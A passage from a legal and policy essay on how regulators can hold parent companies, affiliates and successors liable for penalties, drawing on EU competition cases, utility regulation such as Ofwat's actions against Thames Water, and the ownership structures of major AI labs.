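In the leading case, Italy's competition authority fined Ente tabacchi italiani (ETI), a public body, €20 million in 2003 for fixing cigarette prices with Philip Morris. The fine also covered the earlier conduct of AAMS, the state body that ran the country's tobacco business until the government transferred it to ETI in 1999. ETI argued that it should not pay for AAMS's breach because AAMS still existed. The European Court of Justice's press release on its 2007 judgment, *Responsibility for breach of the competition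 rules can be passed on*, explains that ETI could bear the whole penalty if the Italian court found that the same ministry had controlled both bodies.

The Court later applied the same reasoning to a private group. According to Steptoe's *European Commission vs Versalis and Eni*, the Italian energy company Eni had moved a rubber business between subsidiaries in which it held more than 99% of the shares, and the Court allowed the Commission to fine Versalis, the subsidiary that ended up with the business. The hypothetical transfer to the sister company is much the same, since one parent controls both companies.

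A subsidiary may still be liable for earlier breaches when a group moves a business into it and soon sells it. ITR, an Italian member of a cartel in marine hoses, put its hose business into a new subsidiary and sold that subsidiary to the American manufacturer Parker-Hannifin about a month later. Fieldfisher's *Let's talk successors* records that the General Court cut the resulting fine from €25.61 million to €6.4 million because it found too few links between Parker and ITR to hold Parker liable for ITR's conduct before the sale in January 2002. The court disregarded the earlier transfer within ITR's group because it had lasted only a month and was a step towards the sale. The Court of Justice rejected that reasoning in 2014. According to the law firm Steptoe, it held that continuity can apply to a transfer within a group, however short the transfer is and whatever its purpose. The new subsidiary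 could therefore become liable for the breach during that month and remain liable after Parker bought it.

An independent buyer of assets is usually not liable for the seller's past violations. The European Commission fined Coveris, a packaging company, over a cartel involving a business that Coveris had since sold. The General Court confirmed that Coveris was liable and that the Commission could not have fined the buyer instead. According to Mondaq's *General Court of the European Union reasserts that the seller is liable*, liability passes with the assets only if the company that held them has ceased to exist "legally or economically".

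The buyers in *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019) had dissolved the companies they bought. One buyer acquired a member of the Finnish asphalt cartel in June 2000, took over its business the following February and had wound it up by January 2002. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court fined the buyers in 2009, and the City of Vantaa then sued them for damages. Finnish law would normally have protected them, since it lifts the corporate veil only when someone has used a group structure in a "reprehensible or artificial manner". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law decides who is liable, and warned that companies could otherwise escape by "simply changing their identity through restructurings, sales or other legal or organisational changes".

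German law used to allow a fine on a successor only if the new company was nearly identical to the old one, so groups could avoid fines by moving assets to affiliates and letting the fined company disappear. The German Supreme Court confirmed this loophole, according to JD Supra. In 2016 the Federal Cartel Office had to drop €128 million in fines against two sausage makers in the Tönnies group, because the group had dissolved both after moving their main assets to other companies. Parliament changed the law the next year.

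These cases suggest that corporate groups will restructure to avoid a fine if it is large enough and the law allows it. An AI developer can move more easily than a sausage factory because its main assets are files, contracts and people. But the continuity principle grew out of the word "undertaking", so its place in the EU AI Act is as uncertain as that of the rest of the competition-law approach. The principle also would not answer X.AI Holdings' plea about the period before the company existed, since X.AI Holdings acquired the businesses that ran X and did not replace them.

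In American law, a company that merges with a wrongdoer takes on its liabilities, but a company that only buys its assets generally does not, unless it agreed to, the sale was in effect a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties meant to defraud creditors. Most courts look for continuity of ownership before they find a merger or a mere continuation, so these two exceptions are more likely to apply to a transfer within a corporate group than to a sale to an unrelated buyer.

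Fining an innocent buyer is the weakest part of the EU approach. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes treating such buyers as substitutes who pay on the wrongdoer's behalf, and only when the authority cannot collect any other way. The proposal borrows from section 81a of the German competition act, which lawmakers added in 2017 after the sausage case. It would also require escrow accounts, in which a third party holds money until it is clear who is entitled to it. If a buyer paid $200 million for a lab and left $30 million of it in escrow until the regulator's deadline for a case had passed, the lab's former owners would bear the fine and the buyer would only pass it on.

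### When the model itself changes hands

The early RAISE Act also covered transfers of models. Under the version in the New York State Senate, a person who transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, passed the status and duties of a large developer to the recipient. This rule lasted longer than most of the bill and, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, was still in the text that went to the governor.

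She signed that text in December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment dropped the transfer rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a model or started to, and someone who buys a finished model may not have done either. But it requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. A privately held developer must also name its recent owners in the statement, so the state will at least have a record of who left.

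Dropping the rule leaves a gap, since a buyer that only runs a frontier model may have no duty to publish a safety framework for it. But the rule did not require the recipient to have any money, so a developer could have passed its status, and responsibility for every later breach, to a sister company that had none. It also did not cover penalties for earlier breaches. A better version would give the new owner the developer's duties and keep the old owner liable as a guarantor for a few years.

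### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

Large technology companies sometimes take over most of an AI lab's work without buying the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, and most of its roughly seventy staff. Microsoft reportedly paid around $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its models, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal was a merger it could review, then cleared it. Nobody has suggested that either company was avoiding a penalty, and none of the AI safety fines discussed so far was then in force.

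Suppose instead that a lab owed a $30 million penalty for breaking a safety rule before such a deal, and that the deal left it a shell with no staff or products. Most of the rules would not make the company that hired its staff liable for the penalty.

- The SB 1047 clause applied to affiliated entities, and a licensee that owns no shares is not an affiliate.
- Veil-piercing reaches owners, so it fails for the same reason.
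- New York's abandoned transfer rule required the old developer to keep no rights, so a non-exclusive licence would have avoided it.
- American successor rules would probably not apply either, because the lab's investors do not become owners of the hiring company.
- Economic continuity has the best chance. The two companies have no common parent, but a shell that no longer trades has arguably ceased to exist economically. Inflection itself, which carried on in business, would not fit.

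The regulator does not need another debtor if the lab still has its licence fee, since $650 million would cover a $30 million fine more than twenty times over. But the lab might pay the fee out to its investors and then stop doing business. Most American states let creditors recover such payments from the people who received them, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return and was left unable to pay its debts. The creditor usually has four years to sue and does not have to prove that the company intended to cheat anyone. A state with a claim for a penalty could use these laws against the investors, who were by far the most likely to profit from the breach.

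Making the hiring company liable would make it more expensive to rescue a failing lab, and researchers have every right to change jobs. But the hiring company knows about the deal before anyone else and controls the payment, so a legislature could instead require it to notify the regulator and keep part of the fee in escrow. This is a lighter burden than liability for a breach it did not commit.

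### Who ends up bearing the cost

A company that pays a fine may recover the money from another company. A cloud host that expects to share a developer's fines will ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it. That promise is worth little if the developer has only $3 million and the host's share is much larger. An indemnity from the developer's parent company is worth far more, and may be the only way for the host to learn how much confidence the parent has in its subsidiary.

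California's SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to others in exchange for access to its products. A developer could not have made a distributor pay the developer's penalties as a condition of selling the model. The ban would not obviously have affected indemnities from a parent to its subsidiary, or from a developer to its host.

Courts sometimes refuse to let a wrongdoer pass on its own fine. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket group Safeway from recovering a price-fixing penalty from the directors and employees it blamed. A host fined for knowingly helping with a developer's breach might likewise be unable to recover the fine from the developer. A host that was jointly liable for the developer's fine and paid it would have a stronger claim, because the developer committed the breach.

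Companies can also escape a penalty by insuring against it. Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises to insure against its fines, since a fine that an insurer pays does little to deter misconduct. California bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's own wilful act, which leaves room to argue that penalties for careless breaches are insurable. An AI law that makes parent companies liable should specify whether its penalties can be insured, or corporate groups will buy cover wherever the rules allow it.

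Companies that are jointly liable for a penalty also have to divide it among themselves. In the EU, the Court of Justice decided in 2014 that national courts settle the shares. Reimbursement is less certain under American law. The Supreme Court refused in 1981 to let antitrust defendants recover contributions from one another, because Congress had not provided for it. If outside investors own 40% of the sister company and the regulator collects $27 million from it, those investors lose $10.8 million because of an order from the parent's head of products. A statutory right to reimbursement from the parent would shift that loss to the parent.

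When an American company is liquidated in bankruptcy, ordinary creditors are paid before the state collects any fine that does not compensate anyone. The regulator may continue its case and establish how much the developer owes, but it cannot seize the money. Suppose the hypothetical parent recorded its monthly payments as loans, now totalling $4 million, and the developer owes other creditors $2 million. If there is $3 million to share out, the parent and the other creditors get half of what they are owed. The parent collects $2 million and the state gets nothing, although a court can rank the parent's claim lower if the parent behaved unfairly.

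A foreign parent is even harder to penalise. American courts do not enforce other countries' penalties, and foreign courts generally do not enforce American ones. The 1892 case that supplied the two tests used in *Kokesh* was about whether a judgment was penal and so unenforceable elsewhere. An American court may also lack power over the parent. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a German carmaker could not be sued in California over events in Argentina merely because its subsidiary sold cars in the state. A parent that ordered a release aimed at Californian customers would be easier to sue, but the regulator would still have to collect from whatever the parent owns locally, including money that local customers owe it. The regulator may therefore collect more from a joint penalty on a sister company with a large local business than from one on a far richer parent abroad.

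### Lawful structures and evidence of purpose

Corporate groups have many ordinary reasons to keep companies separate, such as getting a local licence, bringing in a minority investor or selling one business without the others. The Louisiana Legislature took this view in *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024), which restricts the grounds on which courts can treat two companies as one. Its summary criticises the old case law for relying on signs of control that are "lawful and commonly found among affiliated business entities".

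The objection is strongest against a test like SB 1047's, because limiting liability is lawful and is the reason most subsidiaries exist. Every parent that sets up a company to develop a risky product has purposely limited its liability. The test therefore depends on the word "unreasonably", which the clause did not explain. An arrangement that leaves the developer with $3 million and its parent with $40 billion might seem normal until a disaster makes it look unreasonable.

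English law avoids much of this uncertainty by looking at timing. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that an asbestos group could arrange its companies so that future liabilities would fall on one of them. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption reasoned that a court may pierce the veil when someone already under a legal obligation uses a company to evade it. Under that reasoning, a court could pierce the veil in the hypothetical transfer because it happened after the breach, but not merely because a thinly funded developer had been set up two years earlier.

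Timing is also much easier to prove than purpose. A regulator with ordinary powers can get board minutes, bank records and the dates on which the staff and model moved. It will seldom find a document showing that the purpose was to escape a fine. The most candid explanation is likely to be in a lawyer's advice, which is normally confidential. American courts make an exception when the client wanted help with a crime or fraud, but keeping a subsidiary's debts separate is not a crime or fraud.

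Courts have long relied on circumstantial evidence to decide whether a debtor is hiding assets. They consider whether the debtor transferred property to an insider, had already been threatened with a lawsuit, transferred nearly everything it owned, and received a fair price. All of these factors would count against the hypothetical parent if the sister company paid little or nothing for the model.

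A legislature could turn those facts into a presumption. If a developer's assets moved to an affiliate after the breach, and the developer can no longer pay, the affiliate and the parent would owe the fine unless they proved that the affiliate had paid a fair price. That defence would depend on a valuation rather than anyone's state of mind, so an honest group could prepare by getting the valuation before the transfer. For structures that existed before any breach, the regulator should still have to prove control, knowledge or a deliberate scheme, because the presumption would otherwise make nearly every parent liable.

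## How penalties work in regulated utility groups

Utility regulators usually set conditions on a group's structure beforehand, so they rarely have to ask why the group arranged its companies as it did. They attach most of those conditions to the licence of the company that runs the service. If someone else in the group causes a breach, the licensed company normally still pays the penalty.

In a typical utility group, the licensed company owns the pipes, wires or reactor and charges prices that a regulator sets or approves. A holding company owns its shares, often through a chain of other companies, and may have large debts of its own. Sister companies do unregulated business, such as energy trading or property development. At Thames Water, Britain's largest water supplier, the licensed company is Thames Water Utilities Limited. Its parent is Thames Water Utilities Holdings Limited, and further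 up the chain is Kemble Water Holdings Limited, whose owners include a Canadian pension fund.

A utility's holding company can harm customers, who have no other supplier, without breaking a safety rule itself. It can take money the utility needs for repairs as dividends. It can also have the utility overpay a sister company for services, then ask the regulator for higher prices to cover the cost.

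### Why regulators start with the licence

A utility regulator has clear authority over the company that holds the licence, while the parent may be abroad or otherwise outside its jurisdiction. The licensed company is easy to supervise because it can't move its pipes elsewhere, but it is harder to punish. If a fine bankrupted it, homes would still need water, and the regulator would have to find someone else to run the service.

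Regulators therefore rely heavily on ring-fencing, meaning rules that keep a regulated company's money, assets and management apart from the rest of its group. Unlike a fine, which takes money out of the utility after a failure, ring-fencing keeps money in and may prevent the failure. Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) describes two such conditions in the licences of water companies in England and Wales, which Ofwat regulates. The first is a "cash lock-up", which stops a company from transferring money or assets to associated companies without Ofwat's approval, with some exceptions, after a trigger such as a poor credit rating. The second allows dividends only under a policy that follows set principles.

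Neither condition makes the owner put money in when the utility runs short. Regulators have found that much harder to achieve.

### The American holding company Acts

In the 1920s, American financiers used chains of holding companies to control power companies cheaply. Suppose a power company has shares worth $100 million. One holding company buys just over half of them, a second buys just over half of the first, a third buys just over half of the second, and an investor buys just over half of the third. If none of the holding companies has other assets or debts, the investor controls the power company with little more than $6 million. State regulators could do little about a chain that ran through several states.

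Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Anyone with 10% or more of the votes in an electric or gas utility generally counted as a holding company and had to register with the SEC. Registered companies needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy utilities and could not borrow from their own utility subsidiaries. The Act also broke up sprawling groups and generally allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

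The 1935 Act changed who could own a utility and on what terms, so regulators had less need to make a parent pay for its subsidiary's breach. Congress replaced it with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 2005, which mainly lets federal and state regulators inspect the books of holding companies and their affiliates to check the costs behind a utility's prices. The federal energy regulator also reviews mergers and can fine anyone who manipulates wholesale power markets, utility or not.

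### California's conditions on parent companies

Holding companies that operated mainly in one state could claim an exemption from most of the 1935 Act, so the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was largely responsible for supervising those in California. In 1985 San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) asked the CPUC for permission to form a parent holding company so that it could expand into other businesses. The CPUC agreed, with 20 conditions, and SDG&E dropped the plan because it disliked some of them. Southern California Edison accepted similar conditions in 1988, and SDG&E and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) did so in the mid-1990s.

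The conditions required each utility to pay dividends as if it were an independent company. Its parent's directors also had to give "first priority" to the capital the utility needed to serve its customers. For SDG&E and PG&E, the CPUC could audit the whole group at the shareholders' expense.

The conditions mattered in 2000 and 2001, when wholesale electricity prices rose sharply and left the utilities short of cash. In April 2001 the CPUC opened an investigation because it was concerned that the utilities had sent their parents billions of dollars since deregulation, some of it while in financial distress, and that the parents had then failed to help them.

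The parents replied that the CPUC could regulate only utilities, and that their promises were contracts, which only an ordinary court could enforce. In *PG&E Corp. v. Public Utilities Commission* (Jones, 2004), a California appeals court rejected both arguments. The parents did not dispute that the CPUC could set conditions when it approved the new structures, and the court reasoned that this power implied a power to enforce the conditions. The court also found that the conditions were regulatory orders. Treating them as contracts would have let a trial court interfere with the CPUC's decisions, which state law forbids.

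The court held that the CPUC has no general authority over parent companies and can enforce only conditions that are "cognate and germane" to regulating the utility. Edison International, one of the parents, warned that the CPUC could end up regulating everyone who did business with a utility. Jones called that fear "overblown", because most suppliers have never agreed to conditions in an order approving their formation.

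The court did not decide what "first priority" required, because the CPUC had not yet found that anyone had broken the condition. The parents argued that it covered only long-term investment in the utility's plant and equipment. The CPUC thought that in some circumstances a parent had to provide every type of capital, including cash to pay the bills. PG&E had encouraged that reading. According to the CPUC, PG&E's own witnesses had said at the hearings on its new structure that the holding company would be a source of cash if the utility got into trouble. Commissioner Brown added the fair qualification that a parent did not have to keep sending cash without limit when the CPUC itself had set prices too low to cover the utility's costs.

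The investigation was therefore still preliminary three years after it began. PG&E's utility had meanwhile gone through bankruptcy. Under the settlement that ended it, customers were to pay off $2.21 billion of the utility's costs, after tax, over nine years, and PG&E's parent kept the utility. California's funding condition, which both parents and utilities had accepted, did not produce the money when the utility needed it.

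Part of the delay was avoidable. In the 1980s, SDG&E offered to sign a contract with its parent that would have let the CPUC sue either company for breaking the conditions. The CPUC rejected the offer as unnecessary. Similar contracts in each group would have given the CPUC an undisputed way to sue the parent companies in 2001, although it would still have had to prove what "first priority" meant.

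### Fining the utility for its affiliates, and outsiders for their help

Under section 798 of its *Public Utilities Code*, California can fine a utility up to three times the payment for wilfully overpaying an affiliate, or accepting too little from one, in order to benefit the affiliate. A prohibited payment of $10 million could therefore cost the utility $30 million in fines, while the affiliate kept the $10 million. If the same parent wholly owns both companies, the group still loses money unless the utility can recover the fine from its customers.

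Section 798 applies only if the utility has also tried to recover the payment through its prices. The CPUC dealt with a similar attempt by San Gabriel, a water utility. San Gabriel wanted customers to pay for land, and a return on it, without disclosing that it had bought the land from an affiliate. The affiliate had paid significantly less for it a year and a half earlier.

The CPUC has also penalized a utility for failing to control its affiliate. In 1998 it ordered PG&E's utility to pay $1.68 million over conduct by its affiliate, PG&E Energy Services, that the utility had allowed, according to the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Decision 98-11-026* (1999).

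Under *Public Utilities Code section 2111*, California can also fine any person or corporation "other than a public utility" that knowingly breaks the rules on utilities, disobeys a CPUC order, or "procures, aids or abets" a violation. The penalty is $500 to $50,000 per offence, and applies only where no other penalty does. Another section counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a parent that defied an order for a year could owe up to $18.25 million, which is small compared with the billions the CPUC was investigating in 2001.

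Section 2111 does not make clear whether a supplier must know of an order to be penalized for helping a utility break it. The word "knowingly" appears once, at the start, and is not repeated in the later words about disobeying orders and helping a utility to do so. A supplier that didn't know of the order could argue that "knowingly" governs the whole sentence, and a regulator could argue that it doesn't. The section also requires a valid order, so it did not settle the dispute with the holding companies, and the CPUC did not rely on it there.

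US nuclear regulation is more precise about what a contractor must know to be in breach. Since 1991, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule against deliberate misconduct has covered a plant's contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and consultants, and their employees. They may not intentionally do something they know would put the plant's licensee in breach, or give the NRC or the licensee information they know to be materially false or incomplete. If a contractor's inspector certifies welds she never examined, the NRC can act against her under this rule. It can also act against the licensee, which stays responsible for work it contracts out. An inspector who examined the welds badly but honestly would not have broken the rule.

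The rule makes the contractor's own act a violation, so the NRC doesn't have to show that the contractor took part in running the plant. The American banking regulator lost its case against Grant Thornton because it couldn't show the equivalent for a bank. In practice the NRC usually bars individuals from nuclear work instead of fining them. Suppliers also have a separate duty to report serious defects in what they sell, and their directors and officers can owe civil penalties for knowingly failing to report them.

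### Promises from the owners of British utilities

British regulators put the duty to bind the parent on the subsidiary. A water company in England or Wales must obtain a legally enforceable undertaking from its "Ultimate Controller" and, if that is someone else, its UK holding company. An Ultimate Controller is anyone who can control the company or "materially influence" its policy or affairs. Ofwat's *Consultation under section 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) lists what the owners of small water companies, which typically serve new developments, have to promise:

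- to give the company the information it needs to comply with its licence;
- to do nothing that might cause it to break the law or its licence;
- to keep a minimum number of independent directors on its board;
- to provide the resources it needs to meet its obligations.

The last promise is the most valuable, but it is hard to make work. The licence of ESP Water, a small company, required its owner to provide whatever money Ofwat decided was necessary. Ofwat proposed to replace this with a duty to supply "all necessary resources", including staff and assets, when the company demanded them in writing. The proposed duty is broader, but it depends on a subsidiary's directors making a written demand of the people who can dismiss them.

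Enforcement has the same weakness. The water consumer body CCW noted in *Ofwat's consultation on change of control general policy* (2018) that companies had to obtain these undertakings but could not enforce them, and it welcomed Ofwat's plan to change that. Even with the change, a subsidiary has to take action against its own parent. Energy network licences go further by letting the energy regulator, Ofgem, direct the company to enforce the undertaking. While the undertaking is missing or broken, the company generally can't make new agreements with its controller without Ofgem's consent. This cuts off some of the parent's benefits from owning the utility without fining the parent.

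### Thames Water's dividends

In May 2023, a new licence condition began requiring water companies to link dividends to performance. Thames Water was the first company to face a penalty under it, over payments of £195.8 million made in the following year (Ofwat, 2024).

| Payment by Thames | Amount | Who received it | Ofwat's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 dividend | £37.5 million | Its holding company | Penalty on Thames |
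| March 2024, for pension contributions | £27.1 million | Its holding company, to pay into pension schemes on Thames's behalf | Accepted |
| March 2024, linked to tax losses | £131.3 million | Other companies in the Kemble group, which received the losses | Penalty on Thames, and a price adjustment |

The largest payment was a non-cash transfer of tax losses from Thames to other companies in its group, which left Thames unable to use those losses to reduce its own future tax. A utility's prices normally allow for its tax bill, so customers would have paid the extra tax. Ofwat said it would adjust Thames's price limits to prevent this.

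Thames Water argued that it needed to pay the dividends to keep its access to debt markets, while Ofwat saw them as an "extraction of value", according to ITV News' *Thames Water fined for 'unjustified' dividend payments to shareholders* (2024). The fine was £18.2 million, or about 11% of the payments Ofwat objected to. The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024) explains that Ofwat started from 1% of relevant turnover and cut it to 0.75% because this was the first case of its kind. Only Thames owed the fine, and neither the fine nor the price adjustment recovered any of the dividends from the companies that had received them.

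In May 2025 Ofwat confirmed the penalty and added one of £104.5 million, its largest ever, for failures in Thames's sewage operations, bringing the total to £122.7 million. Ofwat agreed to a payment plan, according to *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower* (Katz, 2025). Thames paid £24.5 million by the end of September 2025. The other £98.2 million is due 30 days after a financial restructuring that improves the company's cash position, 30 days after the company leaves special administration (a court-supervised regime that keeps a failing utility running), or on 31 March 2030, whichever comes first.

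None of those things had happened by early December 2026. Thames's debts had reached £19.81 billion, and its lenders had agreed to provide another £2.4 billion to keep it going until the following autumn, according to LBC's *Profits fall and debts rise for Thames Water in heatwave-hit first half*. A consortium of more than 100 creditors was offering to take over the company, put in £3.5 billion of new equity and write off £6.4 billion of its debt. Ofwat expected to give its answer early in 2027.

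### Owners who left and lenders who stayed

Thames Water's shareholders cancelled their planned investment in 2024 and withdrew. They took their directors off its board, and the company stopped consulting them as it used to. Ofwat nevertheless decided that they were still the company's Ultimate Controllers. Campbell (2025), an executive director at Ofwat, explained why in *Letter to Rt Hon Liam Byrne MP*. Ofwat asks whether an owner can influence the company, whether or not it does, and the shareholders' agreement that gave them their rights was still in place.

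Ofwat did not treat the creditors as controllers because they had no right to appoint directors or veto the company's plans, and no binding agreement to act together. This is a reasonable legal reading of the licence, but it meant that the promises came from investors who had given up on the company, not from the lenders who decided whether it could pay its staff.

The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee objected to this in *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026). It recommended applying the safeguards for Ultimate Controllers to creditors who become, or are likely to become, a company's owners in practice. It also wanted ministers to be able to start special administration earlier if a failing company did not follow a direction to raise new equity.

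Ofwat's strongest remaining threat against Thames is special administration, in which investors could lose heavily. Officials have reportedly said that it is available only if a company is insolvent or can't provide a basic service. Good Law Project (2026), a campaign group, disputes this. Thames broke its licence when it lost its investment-grade credit ratings, and in 2024 Ofwat accepted formal promises to restore them instead of ordering it to comply. The group argues that Ofwat could end that arrangement, issue an order Thames couldn't obey, and then ask the High Court to appoint an administrator. The MPs thought the law so vague that any attempt to use it on performance grounds alone would risk a legal battle. No court has settled the question for Thames, and the uncertainty weakens the threat's effect on owners and lenders.

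### Whether customers or shareholders pay

An ordinary company that raises its prices to recover a fine may lose customers to its rivals. A water company has no rivals, so the regulator has to stop it from passing fines on to customers. Roughly speaking, a regulated utility may charge customers for its operating costs, depreciation and tax, plus a set rate of return on the value of its assets. If the regulator counted a fine as an operating cost, customers would pay all of it, and the owners would have no financial reason to avoid the next one.

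Ofwat excludes fines from customers' bills, and it said Thames and its investors would pay the £122.7 million (BBC, *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*). But customers can still bear some of the cost indirectly if fines make investors see a utility as riskier, because the regulator may then have to allow a higher rate of return at the next price review. For a utility with £20 billion of assets, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would cost customers £20 million a year, more than Thames's fine for the dividends.

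A utility that can't raise new money may also pay fines by postponing repairs. The MPs describe a "doom loop" in which fines leave a failing company with less to spend on improving. They expect Thames to accrue more than £900 million in penalties over five years, about £180 million a year. Thames invested £1.52 billion in the six months to September 2026, so a year of penalties would equal about three weeks of that spending. That loss matters to a company with too little money, but it's too small to explain why Thames is failing.

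Regulators sometimes ask for repairs instead of a fine. Yorkshire Water agreed in 2025 to a £40 million package, of which £36.6 million was for work on storm overflows that spill sewage into sensitive areas. Northumbrian Water and its shareholders agreed to a £15.7 million package. These arrangements benefit the people the breach harmed, but they deter future breaches only if the owners provide money that the company would not have spent anyway.

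Making the Thames group jointly liable would have helped only if the liability had extended to the investors at the top. Kemble Water Finance, one of the companies between Thames and its investors, defaulted on its own debts in April 2024, so a claim against the companies in between would probably also have gone unpaid. The investors could have paid, but by then they had decided that their shares weren't worth further investment.

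The creditors' offer now includes £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems if Ofwat temporarily waives some performance penalties, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. The MPs reject such relief as a reward for failure. The creditors can reply that they did not own Thames when it paid the dividends. If Ofwat accepts their plan without waiving the deferred fines, the remaining £98.2 million will fall due 30 days after the creditors take over.

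## How AI corporate groups and cloud partnerships differ from utilities

Utility regulators have power over a holding company mainly because its subsidiary needs a licence, or because the group once needed approval for its structure. An American AI lab needs no licence to train or release a model. A parent company also normally owns the utility's shares, picks its board and decides whether to put in more money, whereas at some AI labs different people do each of these things.

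The leading American labs have four main ownership structures. Google and Meta own their labs outright. SpaceX, an industrial group, owns xAI. A foundation controls OpenAI, and Microsoft is a large shareholder. Anthropic is independent, but its biggest outside investors also sell it computing power.

### Labs that belong to a larger company

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which Alphabet wholly owns. Meta builds its models in an internal division. Neither lab has outside shareholders who could claim a say in its releases. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, runs them in its own data centres and sells them through its own cloud service, so it does not need a cloud partner or a revenue-sharing agreement. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's.

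A regulator would have little trouble collecting a fine from an AI corporate group, because the company that breaks the rule either has the money or is wholly owned by one that does. DeepMind might have become a harder case if it had won the more independent legal structure it spent years negotiating for, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

When the European Commission fined X in December 2025, it did not name SpaceX as a debtor. SpaceX then bought xAI, and X with it, with shares in February 2026. It went public in June at a value of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so he still controls the lab, now called SpaceXAI.

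The lab's legal form matters more at SpaceX than at Google, because xAI joined SpaceX as a separate company with its own debts. If SpaceX keeps xAI as a subsidiary, a fine that binds only the developer is owed by xAI and not by SpaceX. If SpaceX absorbs the lab, SpaceX itself owes the fine. The group could switch between these structures without changing who works on the models or who directs them.

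### OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft

According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft holds 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. Those percentages match the October 2025 restructuring. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that Amazon has since invested $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, so the foundation's and Microsoft's stakes are probably a little lower now.

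At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares in OpenAI worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the foundation's safety committee can also order OpenAI to halt the release of a model, a power that few owners have in writing.

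Microsoft's rights are commercial. The two companies rewrote them in April 2026, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the main terms:

- OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of what it earns from selling its products until 2030, including sales on rival clouds, up to a cap that neither company has disclosed.
- OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, but its products must launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
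- Microsoft loses its exclusive right to host the models, and OpenAI loses a clause that could have cut Microsoft off once it built a system that outperforms people at most valuable work.

Microsoft also keeps a non-exclusive licence to the models through 2032, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, though The Irish Times describes the licence as continuing after 2032.

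Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at year end (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*. A fifth of that would be $10 billion a year, before the cap.

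The arrangement may change again soon. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company will be ready to list its shares in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

### Anthropic and the investors that supply it

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, an independent trust and its largest outside investors hold different kinds of stock. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that American companies make before they sell shares to the public, the company describes three that matter for control:

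- A company formed by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Strategic partners such as cloud companies hold shares with no vote, which generally turn into voting shares if the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

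The founders' share and the trust's share carry no right to any profit. Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so four of the seven founders can decide, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. In the commentator thezvi's reading, given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. If fewer than three founders remained at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition would begin, after which the founders would lose their special share and the power it gives them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

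Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if all its convertible notes became shares, but the notes can convert only while Amazon holds 12% or less. Amazon can waive that cap, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, so it is a weak limit. Google can also waive its own cap of 14.99%.

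Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has a similar commitment of at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Counting leases and other deals, thezvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

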